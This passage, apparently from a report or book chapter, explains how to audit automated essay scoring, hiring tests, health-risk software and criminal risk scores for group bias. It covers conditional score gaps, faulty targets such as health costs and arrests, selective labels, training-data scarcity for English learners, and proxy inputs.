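conditional score gap at grade g = engine's average for group A at grade g − engine's average for group B at grade g

where g is the readers' grade. If essays to which readers gave 60 average 60 from the engine in group A and 56 in group B, the gap at that grade is four points. It may be zero at 40.

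Checking agreement at every grade can reveal errors concentrated in one part of the scale. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with a biology expert on answers written in Hebrew by 152 high-school students. The two questions were about how smoking and anaemia affect exercise, and the rubric had ten yes-or-no points. A second human expert agreed with the first about equally well on good, bad and middling answers. The language models did well at both ends of the scale and much worse in the middle. When an answer deserved between four and six points, GPT-4o, given only two marked examples for each rubric point, differed from the expert on an average of at least three of the ten rubric points. A smaller model trained on answers from 669 earlier students did better on these answers.

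If an engine is less accurate on half-right answers, and group B has more of them than group A, it will make more mistakes on group B's work even if it treats equally good answers alike. A table of overall accuracy by group would show the difference but not its cause. Comparing answers at the same grade would show that the errors are concentrated in the middle of the scale, and that more training examples might help. Until the problem was fixed, group B's pupils would still get less reliable marks.

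Differential item functioning looks for trouble in single questions. An item functions differently if people with the same overall score, but from different groups, have different chances of answering it correctly:

P(correct | total score = t, group A) ≠ P(correct | total score = t, group B).

Suppose the employer adds 20 short questions. Among applicants with 12 right in total, 60% of group A and 40% of group B get question 7 right. The odds of a right answer are 1.5 for group A and 0.67 for group B, a ratio of 2.25. A standard method, Mantel–Haenszel, combines such ratios across all total scores. A ratio far from 1 is a reason to read the question, which may contain an idiom that group B's members don't know or test a legitimate skill that fewer of them have learned. Running the analysis on both the engine's marks and human marks for the same answers helps to show whether the fault lies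 in the question or the engine. If every question is unfair to group B by the same amount, the method won't detect the bias, because the total scores are unfair too and no single question stands out.

### When the reference is wrong

All of these measures except the selection-rate ratio need a reference, such as a human grade, a later arrest or a total score. If the reference is wrong, so is the measure, and the mistake can be large enough to reverse the conclusion.

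The example of the 1,000 applicants assumed that somebody knows who is qualified. Suppose instead that the record comes from supervisors, and that 500 people in group B are qualified, the same number as in group A, but the supervisors wrongly record 200 of them as unqualified. The test passes 20% of everyone recorded as unqualified, so it fails 160 of these 200. It also fails 60 of the 300 recorded as qualified, as in the original table. In total it wrongly fails 220 of the 500, so the true false negative rate for group B is 44%. An auditor using the supervisors' records would report 20% for both groups and call the test fair. The selection-rate ratio of 0.76, which does not use those records, was a better indication of the problem.

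Even unbiased random error in human marks can make a fair engine look biased. In the science exam, the true averages were 70 at Northfield and 60 at Southfield. Suppose mastery varies within each school with a standard deviation of 10, and human marks contain random error with a standard deviation of 5. Among pupils to whom the readers gave 65, the expected true level is then 66 at Northfield and 64 at Southfield. Most Southfield pupils are below 65, so those who received that mark were more often lucky, while Northfield pupils who received it were more often unlucky. An engine that measured every pupil perfectly would therefore show a conditional score gap of two points against Southfield. Averaging the marks of two independent readers would cut the gap to about one point. An assessor who finds a small conditional gap between groups with different averages should check the readers' consistency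 before blaming the engine.

ProPublica matched COMPAS scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a larger problem. ProPublica's two-year data included too many reoffenders, and applying the date cut-off properly lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The two error rates hardly change, because one is calculated only among reoffenders and the other only among people who did not reoffend, and the proportions within each group stay about the same. Positive predictive value (PPV) does change, because it is calculated across both groups. If the surplus reoffenders had scores like those of other reoffenders, the PPV for all defendants falls from 61% to roughly 52%. ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction, but the predictive values that both sides quoted were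 too high.

### Which measure to use

| Measure | What it can show | Reference it needs | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | Whether groups pass at similar rates | None | Hiring, as a first check |
| False positive and false negative rates | Whether equally qualified or equally risky people face the same chance of a mistake | The true status of everyone, including people who failed | Risk scoring; hiring trials |
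| Predictive value | Whether a pass or a label is equally accurate in each group | Outcomes for the people who passed or got the label | Hiring; risk scoring |
| Calibration | Whether each score means the same in each group | Outcomes at every score | Risk scoring |
| Standardized mean difference | Whether an engine marks a group higher or lower than readers do | Human marks | Grading |
| Conditional score gap | Whether work of equal quality gets equal marks | Human grades | Grading |
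| Differential item functioning | Whether one question is unusually hard for a group | Total score | Tests with many questions |

For grading, the conditional score gap should come first. Pupils usually complain that their work was as good as somebody else's but got a lower mark, and this gap measures that directly. The exam board can also have readers grade a whole sample, which gives it reference scores for the pupils who failed as well as for those who passed. The standardized mean difference is a quick summary to report alongside the conditional score gap.

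An employer sees how well its recruits perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can calculate the test's predictive value but not its false negative rate. To estimate that rate, it would have to hire some applicants who failed the test, or give the test to existing staff, who are not typical of applicants. This is a practical reason to start with the selection-rate ratio despite its flaw. If the ratio is low, the employer should then check whether the test predicts job performance.

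Which errors matter most in a risk score depends largely on what happens to people who score high. If they are detained, the false positive rate measures the harm to people who would have done nothing wrong. If they get extra help, a false negative is someone who needed help and didn't get it. Chouldechova notes that the US federal courts' risk tool exists partly to direct such help. Calibration is worth requiring in both cases, because officials read the scores as estimates of risk.

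Measured bias depends on the scoring engine as well as the measure. In *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage*, Litman, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied three definitions of fairness to three types of engine that scored how upper elementary pupils used evidence in their writing. Biases by gender, race and family income varied with the type of engine, so a school choosing between products can't assume that a result for one applies to another.

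The impossibility results don't excuse every disparity, though vendors sometimes cite them as if they did. Suppose a better hiring test passes 95% of qualified applicants and 5% of unqualified ones in both groups, so that its error rates are equal. The gap in predictive value shrinks from 17 percentage points to 6 (95% against 89%), and everyone is better off except the unqualified applicants who used to pass. But the selection-rate ratio falls from 0.76 to 0.64, so an assessor who had promised to improve all the measures together would have to break that promise. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation about which condition to give up. The organisation using the score has to decide, and it should publish its reasons along with the other measures.

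### The objection that people are not averages

Every measure above is an average over a group, and critics object that people are entitled to fair treatment as individuals. An assessment can indeed meet these measures without treating individuals fairly. The employer in the original example could reach four-fifths by drawing 20 names at random from group B's 620 failures and passing them. About 18 of the 20 would be unqualified, and nearly all the qualified people whom the test had wrongly failed would still be rejected. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' exception for equal base rates, giving everyone the same score satisfies all three of their conditions, though the score is useless. A group average can also hide differences within the group. For example, a false negative rate of 20% for group B might be 10% for its men and 30% for its women.

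Some researchers have instead proposed individual fairness, a standard under which similar people should get similar scores. Applying it requires deciding which people are similar. Whether two answers that differ only in grammar count as similar, for example, depends on the construct the assessment is meant to measure, and people disagree about constructs just as they do about group measures.

Comparing results by group can reveal unfair treatment that is often invisible in an individual's case. An investigator can't tell from one failed essay whether the engine penalised the writer's dialect or made a random mistake, but can tell by comparing several hundred essays across dialects at the same human grade. Measuring results by group doesn't require anyone to use group-specific cut scores, which make decisions by group and need a separate justification. For the individual, the more useful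 checks are an appeal to a person who will read the work and a paired test, in which an investigator submits the same application twice, changing only the detail that signals group membership.

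## Checking what the system was trained to predict

A model can predict its target accurately for every group and still be biased, because the target itself may be wrong. The error in any score has two parts:

score − construct = (score − target) + (target − construct).

A score can be wrong because of prediction error, which developers routinely measure and try to reduce, or because of target error. If one group's targets are too low on average, a model that predicts them accurately will score that group too low. Comparing the scores with the targets won't reveal this, so an assessor has to check the targets against something else.

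### Health costs in place of health needs

The clearest case comes from American hospitals. Many offer "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and commercial software helps choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product, with rare access to its inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict.

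The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

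The software looked fair when judged by patients' costs, but not when judged by their illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. The Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

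The two results are consistent because Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs had to understate Black patients' needs. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that poorer patients find it harder to reach care, that Black patients have less trust in the health system, and that doctors may treat them differently.

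To estimate how the illness gap affected selection, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They repeatedly replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used each patient's actual health in the forecast year, which no real model would have in advance.

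A second experiment is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different target. One target was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The researchers then looked at the top 3% of scores among patients kept aside for testing.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
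|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme exists partly to save money.

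The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new target combining health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing records, and the study does not report whether patients later got better care. The count also misses undiagnosed conditions, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

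### Ratings that carry the raters' bias

Since an essay engine learns from human marks, one possible remedy is to remove suspect marks before training. Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018), in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, tried this with 1,840 essays that Brazilian high-school students wrote for a national exam. One rater had marked each essay and written a comment justifying the mark. A linguist listed Portuguese expressions that signal subjectivity, such as words for regret or emphasis, and the researchers measured how close each comment was to those expressions. They then dropped the training essays whose comments were least typical and trained five types of model on the rest.

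The results depended on which marks the researchers used for testing. Removing 30% of the training essays lowered the best model's agreement with the ordinary raters from 0.45 to 0.39 on quadratic weighted kappa. But its agreement with three expert linguists, who had marked 50 separate essays with unlimited time and instructions to be impartial, rose from 0.52 to 0.57. Agreement moved in the same directions for the other four models. An exam board that had only the ordinary raters' marks would have concluded that removing the essays made its model worse.

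This is good evidence that the quality of the marks matters, but weaker evidence about bias. The test set was small, and the researchers had picked essays that the experts scored similarly. They did not compare groups of students, and a rater who expresses regret in a comment hasn't necessarily treated anyone unfairly.

Recruitment software often learns from past hiring decisions or from supervisors' performance reviews. Obermeyer and colleagues note that race and gender biases affect both. Hiring decisions are the worse target because they record whom recruiters liked, not how well anyone did the job. Reviews are based on at least some observation of the work, though a supervisor who gives her favourites the best sales territories will inflate their sales figures as well as their reviews.

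Amazon's recruiting tool is a well-known failure of this kind. The company trained it on past résumés, most of them from men, and abandoned it after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

### Arrests in place of offences

COMPAS and similar tools learn from arrests, but many offences never lead to one. Researchers often treat arrests for violent crime as the most trustworthy, because police have less discretion over them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested that belief on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White.

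Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police cooperate less. They can't separate the two explanations with their data, which exclude unreported crimes.

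If reoffending follows the same pattern, a model trained on violent arrests would understate the risk from Black offenders relative to White ones. The error is probably reversed for drug and traffic offences, since Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for crimes that police go looking for. COMPAS's target mixes all these offences, so an assessor can't assume which group's relative risk it understates. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes designers as choosing between plentiful data on all arrests and scarcer but more meaningful data on violent ones. Even the data on violent arrests miss many crimes. Police made an arrest in only about a quarter of the recorded rapes, so a model trained on arrests would badly underestimate how often sex offenders of either race reoffend.

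*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves mathematically that a faulty target can also make useful-looking inputs harmful. Suppose that two men each have two past arrests. The first lives where half of all offences lead to an arrest, so he has probably committed four. The second lives where a quarter do, so he has probably committed eight. Suppose also that the average person with a record commits four offences over the same period, and that each man's number of offences moves halfway back to that average. The first man will then commit four more offences and the second six, but the first can expect two arrests and the second only 1.5. A model trained to predict arrests and given each man's neighbourhood will therefore rank the first man as the higher risk, although the second will commit more offences. Without the neighbourhood,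 it would score them equally.

The same thing happened with health costs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs, using the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. The model trained without past costs or demographic details identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. It also selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

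### Outcomes known only for the people selected

Sometimes the recorded outcome is a good measure but exists only for some people. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. Medicine has a similar problem, known as verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work published in 1983. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients they suspect of having the disease, so estimates of diagnostic accuracy based on those patients can be wrong for everyone else. The literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also found the problem in hiring, student placement and lending.

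Suppose an employer had 200 applicants, half of whom had taken a career break. In each half, 50 people would have done the job well. The recruiters interviewed everyone but were much stricter with people who had taken a break.

| | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 50 | 50 |
| Hired | 60 | 20 |
| Hired and did well | 42 | 16 |
| Successes as a share of people hired | 70% | 80% |
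| Successes as a share of all applicants | 42% | 16% |

A developer who trains a model only on the people hired will find that a career break predicts success, because only the strongest applicants with a career break were hired. If the developer instead counts every rejected applicant as a failure, a career break will appear to be a serious drawback. The true success rate is 50% for applicants both with and without a career break. Each model would still look accurate if tested on records prepared in the same way as its training data.

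One standard remedy is to give extra weight to the people hired who most resemble those rejected. It fails here because the recruiters relied on interviews, and the data doesn't contain what they saw. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such corrections often fail even when the data contains everything that mattered. One reason is that decision-makers may have rejected every applicant of a certain kind, so there are no similar hires to give extra weight to.

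### How decisions feed the next training set

The employer uses the second model, which counts rejected applicants as failures, to fill 80 jobs from 200 new applicants with the same mix. The model scores people only on whether they have had a career break, so all 80 jobs go to people without one, and 40 of those hired do well. When the developer retrains the model on this round, the records contain 40 successes among the 100 applicants without a break and none among the 100 with one. The model's estimate for people with a career break falls from 16% to zero, although their ability hasn't changed.

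The first developer's mistake is easier to discover because the employer hires the people whose forecasts were too high and sees how they do. The model fills all 80 jobs with people who have had a break, and 40 do well, so the success rate is 50% where the employer expected 80%. Mistakes that keep people out tend to last longer, because an employer that rejects everyone in a group gets no evidence that its forecast for them was too low.

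Police patrols can produce a similar loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) distinguishes crimes that residents report from crimes that officers discover, because officers can discover crime only where they are sent. It cites research on PredPol, a crime-forecasting program. When discovered crimes influenced later patrols, the forecasts moved away from the true crime rate and officers kept returning to the same neighbourhoods. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes Amazon's hiring tool as part of such a loop, but the company abandoned the tool, so the case is better evidence of a biased target than of a loop.

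A decision can also change the outcome it was meant to anticipate. A pupil with a low science score might get extra teaching and pass chemistry because of it. A model trained on her record would then classify similar pupils as not needing extra teaching. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which sets out the ways a proxy target can go wrong, calls this an intervention effect. The training data should record which pupils received help as well as their results.

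### Checks an assessor can make

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks developers of hospital software whether their target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. That is the right question, but anyone who chose costs as the target in good faith would have answered yes. An assessor therefore needs data that could show that the target is a poor proxy.

The easiest check is to compare several candidate targets, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. An employer might have supervisors' ratings, sales, error rates and length of service. The assessor trains the same kind of model on each target, then compares who ranks in the top group and how well each model predicts the other outcomes. She should also compare the targets with one another within each demographic group. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed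 a conventional validity check as a measure. That is probably true of a check that pools all patients, but comparing costs between equally ill Black and White patients revealed the $1,801 gap.

If changing the target changes who gets selected, the choice of target matters, but the comparison can't establish which target is right. Someone has to decide which one best reflects the construct the assessment is meant to measure, preferably before seeing which groups gain. If the selection hardly changes, the targets may all share the same fault. For example, ratings, sales and promotions could agree closely because one supervisor influenced all three.

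If the system was trained to predict human marks, the assessor can have a sample of papers rescored blind. She draws papers from every group and mark level, removes names, schools and earlier marks, and gives the papers to at least two trained readers who have not marked them before. She then compares how the marks changed in each group. The sample needs to be fairly large, because small gaps between groups are hard to distinguish from chance. If the differences between old and new marks have a standard deviation of 0.8 of a mark, a sample of 200 papers from each group can reliably detect only a gap of about 0.16 of a mark or more.

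Blind rescoring can expose readers who reacted to a name or a school's reputation. It can't hide dialect or a second-language writer's grammar, because those are in the answer itself, so new readers who dislike them as much as the original readers did will confirm the original marks. For a science exam, the exam board could have someone rewrite a few dozen answers in standard English without changing the scientific content, and have different readers score the two versions. Performance reviews are harder to check by rescoring, since nobody can watch an employee's past year again.

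To deal with selective labels, an assessor can compare decision-makers who differ in leniency. Suppose that a court assigns cases to judges at random. Among defendants released by judges who release 60%, 24% miss court or face a new arrest. For judges who release 80%, the figure is 30%. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 36% for all defendants, including those the judges detained.

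Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied this idea to 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, assigned by rota to 268 judges. They estimated that 35% of White defendants and 44% of Black defendants would miss court or face a new arrest if judges released everyone. They then tested a model that did not use race and was set to recommend release as often as the judges did. It recommended release about 8 percentage points more often for White defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The estimate was 1.2 points lower when based only on defendants whom judges had released.

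So selective labels made little difference to this estimate, in a city whose judges released 73% of defendants. An employer that hires 5% of its applicants would have to extend the line much further, and the result would be much less certain. The method also needs cases to be assigned to decision-makers more or less at random, which few employers arrange. Many studies of judges also assume that a more lenient judge is, on average, at least as likely to release any given defendant. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* explains how differences in the way judges read evidence can break that assumption. Arnold and colleagues do not rely on it, but their estimate does depend on the extended line being accurate. And since their outcome includes new arrests, comparing judges does not correct any errors in the arrest records.

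When strict and lenient decision-makers agree to reject someone, there is no outcome to learn from. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with consistent expert judgements. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that this assumes consistent rejection means a bad outcome. That may be reasonable when doctors agree that a patient is healthy, but it would be a poor assumption for the recruiters in the example, who might all dislike career breaks. Hiring a few rejected applicants at random would avoid the assumption, though a court could hardly release defendants at random.

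Sometimes nobody has a good measure of the construct. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend first trying to obtain one for a small sample, even one too small to train a model. Where that is impossible, as with undetected crime, they suggest simulating the true outcome under a range of assumptions. They combined real records of 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county with simulated offences. Leaving out the area of arrest improved the forecasts if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, but including it improved them if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Arrest records can't show which assumption is true, so a vendor who uses the area as an input should have to argue for one of them.

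## Checking the training data and the inputs

A model can be biased even when its target is sound. A model trained on carefully checked marks may score some pupils too low because its training data included few papers like theirs, or because one of its inputs reflects a pupil's group more than the pupil's work. An assessor can check the data for both faults before testing any scores.

### Why scarce examples matter

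Training makes the average error over all the marked answers as small as possible, so each group counts in proportion to its size:

average error = (share of answers from English learners × their average error) + (share from other pupils × their average error).

Suppose 100 answers in a science exam consist of very short sentences. Fluent writers wrote 95 of them and deserve 1 mark on average, because they had little to say. English learners wrote the other five and deserve 2 marks, because they put good science into simple English. A crude engine that measures only sentence length must give all 100 answers the same score, and the average squared error is smallest when that score is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05. Each learner then loses 0.95 marks, while the fluent writers gain 0.05 on average.

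With equal numbers from each group, the score would be 1.5. The learners would lose half a mark and the fluent writers would gain the same amount, so balancing the data only splits the error between the two groups. Removing the error requires an input that distinguishes a thin answer from a full answer in plain English, and enough learners' answers to train the engine to use it.

### How a score gap grows

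Scarcity can also cause bias amplification by widening the gap in the readers' marks. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, measured amplification at the top of the mark scale. For each group, take the share of answers to which readers gave the top mark. The engine raises this share when it wrongly promotes a weaker answer (a false positive, FP) and lowers it when it misses a top answer (a false negative, FN):

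engine's top-mark share = readers' top-mark share + FP − FN.

FP and FN here are shares of all the group's answers, unlike the false positive and false negative rates used earlier. Subtracting the learners' equation from the other pupils' gives

bias amplification = engine's gap − readers' gap = (FP for others − FP for learners) + (FN for learners − FN for others).

An invented example shows how the terms behave.

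| | English learners | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Top mark from readers | 40 | 240 |
| Top answers that the engine missed | 16 | 30 |
| Weaker answers that the engine promoted | 6 | 34 |
| Top mark from the engine | 30 | 244 |

The gap in top marks grows from 20 percentage points to 21.4. In the formula, the amplification of 1.4 points is (3.4 − 0.6) + (1.6 − 3.0).

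Wang and colleagues expect both brackets to be positive when learners' top answers are scarce. In this example, the second is negative, even though the engine missed 40% of the learners' top answers and only 12.5% of the other pupils'. The learners had so few top answers that even a high miss rate produces few misses. An assessor who wants to know how the engine scores learners' good answers should therefore calculate the miss rate among those answers as well as the amplification.

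### The California experiment

Wang and colleagues used answers to the California Science Test by pupils in Grade 8, aged about 13 or 14. Readers had marked each short answer 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and on the median question only 3.76% of their answers earned a 2. Many questions had only about 200 answers from English learners, and about 60% of those questions had ten or fewer that earned a 2.

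So few top answers are also too few to test an engine on. The researchers got round this by choosing five questions with roughly 200,000 answers each and training on only 1% of the data set aside for training. By my arithmetic that would be

 about 1,400 answers, some 200 of them from learners and perhaps seven or eight of those with the top mark. The test sets stayed at full size. The engine was BERT, an older language model that developers can retrain for a particular task, and the researchers trained it ten times for each question from different random starting points.

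Amplification appeared on all five questions and ranged from 0.73 to 1.56 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap already in the marks. It averaged 1.19 points, so for every 1,000 pupils in each group, the difference in the number of top marks grew by about 12.

The proposed remedy, BRIDGE, generates the missing answers. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o a top answer by a pupil who was not an English learner and another answer by a learner, and asked it to rewrite the scientific content of the first in the style of the second. A separate model, trained to tell real answers from synthetic ones, filtered out those that looked artificial. The researchers added 20 of the rest to the training data, labelled as learners' answers with a score of 2. For comparison, they tried instead adding 20 real top answers by learners, 20 copies of the ones already there, or 20 paraphrases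 by GPT-4o.

The table gives the average amplification over ten runs, in percentage points. The first and last columns also give the standard deviation between runs, in brackets.

| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 (0.81) | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 (0.85) |
| 2 | 1.32 (0.39) | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 (0.56) |
| 3 | 0.73 (0.66) | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 (0.80) |
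| 4 | 1.56 (1.26) | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 (0.50) |
| 5 | 1.35 (1.02) | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 (0.87) |

On average across the five questions, BRIDGE cut amplification from 1.19 points to 0.67, and real answers cut it to 0.90. Copies and paraphrases made little difference or did harm. The engine's overall accuracy changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point on every question.

These averages are promising, but the runs varied a great deal, and an exam board would use only one trained engine. On question 5, if the runs follow a bell curve, an engine trained with BRIDGE has roughly a one-in-four chance of showing more amplification than one trained without it. On question 4, BRIDGE did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues point out that it did as well there as adding real answers, but those did not reduce amplification either. Either 20 answers were too few for that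 question or scarcity was not its main problem.

Amplification can also fall for two reasons that produce the same net figure. The engine may have stopped scoring learners' good answers too low, or it may have started scoring their weak ones too high. Wang and colleagues take the result on question 1 to mean that the engine no longer underrates high-scoring learners, but only the separate error rates could establish that.

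The method also assumes that content and style can be separated. To support this, Wang and colleagues show that a simple classifier, given two answers with the same mark, one by a learner and one by another pupil, picks out the learner's about 80% of the time. They argue that the difference must be style, because equal marks imply equal content. But a three-mark scale is coarse, and if learners who earn a 2 are more likely than other pupils to have only just earned it, some of the difference is content. The researchers warn that the method may not suit assessments that are partly meant to measure language, and they have not tested it on long essays.

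### How many examples are enough

Another option is to collect more real answers. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on four mixtures of science answers: English language learners only, other pupils only, both in their natural proportions, and both in equal numbers. They covered 21 questions at three sample sizes, with about 30,000, 1,000 or 200 learners' answers per question. They found no bias in accuracy and no distortion of the score gap at the two larger sizes. Problems appeared only at the smallest, which is the same scale as in the BRIDGE experiment.

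So the number of examples seems to matter more than the group's share. If the share alone decided the result, an engine trained on natural proportions would distort the gap at every training-set size. A flexible model can apparently learn how a minority writes once it has been trained on enough of the minority's work, however much of the data comes from the majority. The two papers share authors and a source of data, so they are not independent evidence.

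When the training data held 200 learners' answers and an equal number from other pupils, the gap between the two groups was smaller in the engine's marks than in the human marks. *AI Gender Bias, Disparities, and Fairness* (Latif, Zhai and Liu, 2023) found something similar for boys and girls. Engines trained on both sexes showed smaller gaps than the human graders, and engines trained on one sex showed larger ones. If the human marks were right, the smaller gaps are also errors, because they understate the real difference between the groups.

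### When the error favours the smaller group

Groups with few examples in the training data do not always get lower marks. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring*, Andersen, Mang and colleagues (2025) studied German answers to PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and found that automatic scoring was too generous to pupils who spoke a foreign language at home.

Simple arithmetic can produce that result without any special treatment of the group. Suppose an engine accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, whoever wrote them. In a group with 30% right answers, it accepts 27% + 7%, or 34%. In a group with 60% right answers, it accepts 54% + 4%, or 58%. The weaker group gains four points because it has more wrong answers for the engine to accept by mistake, and the stronger group loses two. In general, when both groups face the same error rates,

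engine's gap = readers' gap × (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate),

so errors that fall equally on both groups shrink the gap. This may or may not be what happened in the German data, but it gives the assessor a useful baseline. Amplification like that in California requires error rates that differ between the groups.

Different error rates between groups don't prove that the engine treats equal answers unequally. One group's answers below the top mark may include a larger share of 1s, and a 1 is easier to mistake for a 2 than a 0 is. The rates therefore have to be compared separately at each mark.

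"English learner" is also a crude label for how somebody writes. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) examined the language quality of physics explanations and found that AI scoring underrated the understanding of students who wrote poorly. It calls earlier evidence on language bias limited and inconsistent, and cites an experiment in which language models scored the content of native and non-native speakers' texts equally accurately. A scoring engine could pass a comparison of English learners with other pupils and still underrate everyone who writes badly, including native speakers.

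### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

Developers often try to prevent bias by removing race or sex from the inputs, but this information can usually still be inferred from other inputs. Suppose that recruiters interviewed 100 men and 100 women of equal ability and hired 40 of the men and 20 of the women. A developer trains a model on those decisions without including sex as an input. The inputs still include rugby club membership, which the recruiters ignored. Of the applicants, 60 of the men and 10 of the women belong to a rugby club.

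Among the 70 rugby players, recruiters hired 40% of the 60 men and 20% of the 10 women, which makes 26 people, or 37%. Among the other 130 applicants, they hired 34, or 26%. The model therefore learns that rugby predicts success. Its score is really a measure of how likely the applicant is to be a man:

score = 20% + 20% × P(man | inputs).

The average score is 33% for men and 27% for women, so deleting sex from the inputs has narrowed the gap from 20 points to about 5. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 30%, it will see 60 men and 10 women. Adding inputs such as first names, schools and hobbies would let the model estimate each applicant's sex more precisely, and the average scores would move back towards 40% and 20%. Removing rugby club membership would help only until the model relied on another substitute for sex.

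In that example, sex predicts hiring only because the target is faulty, and deleting it from the inputs does some good. Deletion can do harm when the target is sound but the same input value predicts different outcomes in different groups. Suppose a university forecasts first-year grades from an entrance test. Of every 1,000 applicants who score 60, 100 are English learners. The test's difficult English lowered their scores, and they will earn 70 in their first year. The other 900 will earn 60. A model that includes English-learner status forecasts both groups correctly. If the university deletes that input to protect the learners, the model forecasts 61 for everyone, which is nine points too low for the learners.

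The risk-assessment tool COMPAS had this problem with sex, as women rated high-risk reoffended less often than men with the same rating. But including the group label can also lower a good student's forecast, as it did when the earlier model took five points off every member of a group. An assessor should have the model trained with and without the label and compare its errors for each group, because principle can't settle which is better. Where the law forbids using the label in scoring, it is better to repair the input, for example by rewriting the entrance test in simpler English.

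An organisation can keep the label out of the model but still hold it in its records, where it is needed for all of these comparisons. In a chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee recommend that privacy rules should not prevent researchers and developers from identifying bias.

### A school's record in place of a pupil's work

An input can also act as a proxy for the construct itself, as in the 2020 grades for A levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. With no exams to mark, the regulator Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. The teachers were optimistic. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), accepting their grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%.

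Ofqual instead predicted a set of grades for each school. It started from the school's past results in the subject and adjusted them if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the grades in the order of the teacher's ranking. If a school's record in physics predicts 10% As, 30% Bs, 40% Cs and 20% Ds, the top two pupils in a class of 20 get As, the next six get Bs, and so on. Even the best physicist the school has ever taught gets an A, because the prediction contains no A*, although the same work could have earned an A* at a school with a stronger record.

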